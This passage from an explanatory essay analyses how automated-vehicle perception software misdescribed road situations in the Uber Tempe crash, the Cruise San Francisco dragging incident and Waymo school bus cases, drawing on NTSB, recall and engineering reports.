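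In these vehicles, the state map is the chain of sensors and software that turns a street into a list of objects with categories, positions and predicted paths. The software can give a misleading description of a pedestrian because it has no suitable category, or because it has one and assigns another. The test is whether the vehicle would still act wrongly if the software always chose the best available category. The car in the ambulance example would still block the ambulance, because "large white vehicle" is the best category it has. This is aliasing by design, and better classification can't fix it. If the best available category would have led to the right action, the software only assigned the wrong one, and a better sensor or classifier may be enough.

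### Tempe, March 2018

The US National Transportation Safety Board's report on the first collision, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes a woman pushing a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crosswalk. A modified Volvo was approaching at about 45 mph with an operator in the driver's seat. Its sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but its software never classified her as a pedestrian.

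The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and a typical goal for its category. It generally gave a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of travelling along the lane, and it could give a bicycle the same goal. Objects in the category "other" had no goal, and the software treated them as stationary. Whenever the software changed an object's category, it stopped using that object's earlier positions.

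| Seconds before impact | Category | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches between vehicle and other | switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the Volvo's lane |
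| 1.2 | bicycle | in the Volvo's lane |

The detection at 5.2 seconds before impact came from the lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. At an ordinary walking pace of 1.4 metres per second, the woman would have moved almost 4 metres, about the width of a lane, between then and 2.5 seconds before impact. But by that point the software had classified her as a bicycle for only a tenth of a second, in which she would have moved 14 centimetres. That was presumably too little movement to outweigh the goal of following the lane.

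At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her on the right. This would have made sense for a stationary object, but she was walking from left to right, so the plan led towards where she was going. Steering around her was no longer possible 0.3 seconds later.

| Real state | Shared description | Action selected |
|---|---|---|
| an object standing still in the next lane | other, no history, stationary | continue |
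| a person walking from the next lane into the Volvo's | other, no history, stationary | continue |
| a cyclist riding along the next lane | bicycle, following the next lane | continue |
| a person pushing a bicycle across the road | bicycle, following the next lane | continue |

Continuing is reasonable in the first and third rows. In the other two, the vehicle needed to brake.

The NTSB concluded that "the system design did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The software assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, though it could still predict a crossing from a person's observed speed as long as it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian. The Tempe case therefore falls between a missing category and a wrongly assigned one. The category "pedestrian" existed and might have been enough, but the software had no built-in assumption that a pedestrian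 would cross there.

The rule about earlier positions is a clearer example of aliasing by design. The vehicle had measured the woman's movement, but the rule dropped that history from her description every time her category changed, even though a log of the changing categories might look like random noise. The Volvo's software discarded information equivalent to what the NAO robot needed a memory to get, which was the information that tells a steady stance from an unsteady one. After the collision, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its category changes.

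An accurate prediction could have come early enough for the Volvo to stop. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 74 metres from the point of collision and travelling at 20 metres per second. Its software could brake at up to 7 m/s² and increase the braking by up to 5 m/s² each second. Within those limits, the car would need about 42 metres to stop, not counting any delay in the brakes.

Uber's vehicles had driven this route about 50,000 times before the collision. Those trips, like the safe catches on the left half of the Catcher screen, are evidence only about the kinds of situation they included.

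### Braking rules and the human operator in Tempe

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system. For most of the last six seconds before impact, she was looking down towards the centre console, where she had put her phone. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its force. It also blamed Uber's poor safety culture, including weak supervision of its operators, as well as the pedestrian's decision to cross there and Arizona's lack of oversight.

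When Uber's software detected an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber had introduced the delay because false alarms could cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres. The software didn't alert the operator when the delay began. In Tempe, the delay ran from 1.2 to 0.2 seconds before impact. By then the permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision, so the software planned only a gradual slowdown. It had no rule for braking hard to make an unavoidable impact less severe.

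The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber considered the two systems incompatible, partly because their radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated how its system would have responded to 20 variations of the woman's movement. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so the real system might have done worse. Still, the result is some evidence that a second system with its own description of the road can prevent a collision when the first system's description is misleading.

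### San Francisco, October 2023

In San Francisco, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres. The engineering firm Exponent reconstructed these events in a report that Cruise (2024) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission.

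According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software chose its response to a collision based on factors such as the other road users involved and the location and severity of the impact. It distinguished impacts to the front, the rear and either side, and determined the location from the object's tracked position just before the impact. The woman was so low and so close to the car that its lidars could detect only her raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side collision.

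| Real state | Shared description | Action selected |
|---|---|---|
| a person beside the car after a side impact | side collision with a vulnerable road user | pull over |
| a person under the car after a frontal impact | side collision with a vulnerable road user | pull over |

Pulling over can prevent a second crash by taking a car out of moving traffic, but a car with a person underneath has to stay where it is. Classifying the collision as frontal would have triggered an emergency stop, so the software had the right category but assigned the wrong one. Cruise said the car would have remained stationary with its updated collision detection software.

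The same software also merged categories in another way, which was harmless. After a collision, it treated every object that wasn't a motor vehicle or similarly large as a vulnerable road user, whether or not it had recognised a person. Exponent therefore concluded that the intermittent classification of the woman as a pedestrian did not affect the decision to pull over. In the Tempe collision, changes of category had been one of the main problems.

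A wrong assignment can still be a systematic error. The lidars' view depended on the position of the woman's body, so a similar accident could produce the same mistake. Cruise's recall report describes the danger as a collision with a pedestrian who is low on the ground in the car's path. The company estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. At those rates, a fleet would need to drive 30 million to 300 million miles for a 95 per cent chance of at least one such collision. Waymo's robotaxis were covering about 2 million miles a week in October 2025, according to *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), a notice from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. At that pace, they would take between 15 weeks and almost three years to drive that far.

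An error in the car's map also contributed. The car had stopped in the outermost lane, where the pull-over rule was supposed to take it, but the map had the edge of the lane wrong, so the software looked for another place to stop. With a correct map, the car might have stayed where it was despite the wrong collision category.

### Information that the Cruise car did not use

A camera on the car's left side showed the woman's feet and lower legs from the impact until the car's final stop. The software briefly detected the legs but neither classified nor tracked them. The car stopped because the software registered a mismatch between the wheels' rotations as a fault in the car. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, notes that the car might otherwise have dragged her up to 30 metres.

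Koopman also says the car behaved as if it had forgotten her. It had begun tracking her 38 seconds before hitting her, and its camera had recorded the Nissan hitting her. A rule that a recently struck pedestrian who disappears may be under the car would have given it a reason to wait. Koopman thinks it should at least have needed permission from remote staff before moving. The staff connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over.

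Earlier, while planning the car's route, the software predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian and checked whether either would conflict with the car's own path, but it didn't consider that the two might collide with each other.

| Real state | Shared description | Action selected |
|---|---|---|
| a Nissan about to stop for a pedestrian in the next lane | neither will enter the car's path | continue |
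| a Nissan about to hit a pedestrian in the next lane | neither will enter the car's path | continue |

This is closer to aliasing by design. The planning software had predicted paths for both the Nissan and the pedestrian, but it had no category for a collision between other road users. Labeling the two more accurately would not have added one.

Experts disagree about whether the car could have avoided her. Exponent calculated that a braking command 0.78 seconds before contact, when she had just landed in the lane, would have been early enough. The car sent one 0.25 seconds before contact. Koopman concludes that it had time to stop. Exponent says the collision may have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted when the Nissan hit her. That is hard to reconcile with its own calculation, because the Nissan hit her 2.1 seconds before the deadline for braking. Exponent also judged that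 a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her, because people take longer to react.

### Stopped school buses

More recent records describe automated cars that stopped for school buses and then drove on while children could still be getting on or off. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains some of these cases. The cars had a rule against getting in the way of priority vehicles, a category that includes public buses and school buses. While a car was yielding to a school bus with its lights flashing, its software could classify the car as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and the car could then move off to clear the way.

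| Real state | Shared description | Action selected |
|---|---|---|
| a bus that needs the car to get out of its way | the car is impeding a priority vehicle | proceed |
| a bus that has stopped for children | the car is impeding a priority vehicle | proceed |

The software could represent a school bus that requires other traffic to stop, since the cars were already stopping for one. It then wrongly concluded that the cars were in the way and gave that conclusion priority over the bus's signals. Waymo had used the rule before, but the behaviour appeared only after an August 2025 software release changed how the cars predicted the actions of other road users. A company can therefore cause its software to put a situation in the wrong category without removing any category from its list.

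Waymo's remedy gives remaining stopped for a school bus priority over moving out of another vehicle's way. This should help even if the software still sometimes mistakes a waiting bus for a blocked one. Waymo finished installing the update on 17 November 2025. It knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions.

An incident in Austin on 12 January 2026 had a different cause. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes a Waymo car that stopped for a school bus and sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out, but a staff member in Michigan replied "No", and the car then drove past the bus.

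The question included the distinction the car needed, so the category was available, but a person assigned it wrongly. Ramakrishnan and colleagues proposed asking for help as the remedy for blind spots, but this depends on an accurate answer. The reply "No" was the same answer the car would have received for a bus with its signals off.

In November 2026 the regulator opened a review of 2,895 Waymo vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reported that most of the incidents the regulator had identified happened after the update. The update may still have had an effect, because the first event that Waymo linked to the fault, on 22 September 2025, came only eight weeks before the update was complete, and almost a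 year passed between its completion and the review. The later incidents may also have several causes. A repeat of the priority error would suggest that the update had failed, whereas a wrong answer from remote staff, as in Austin, would need a different remedy.
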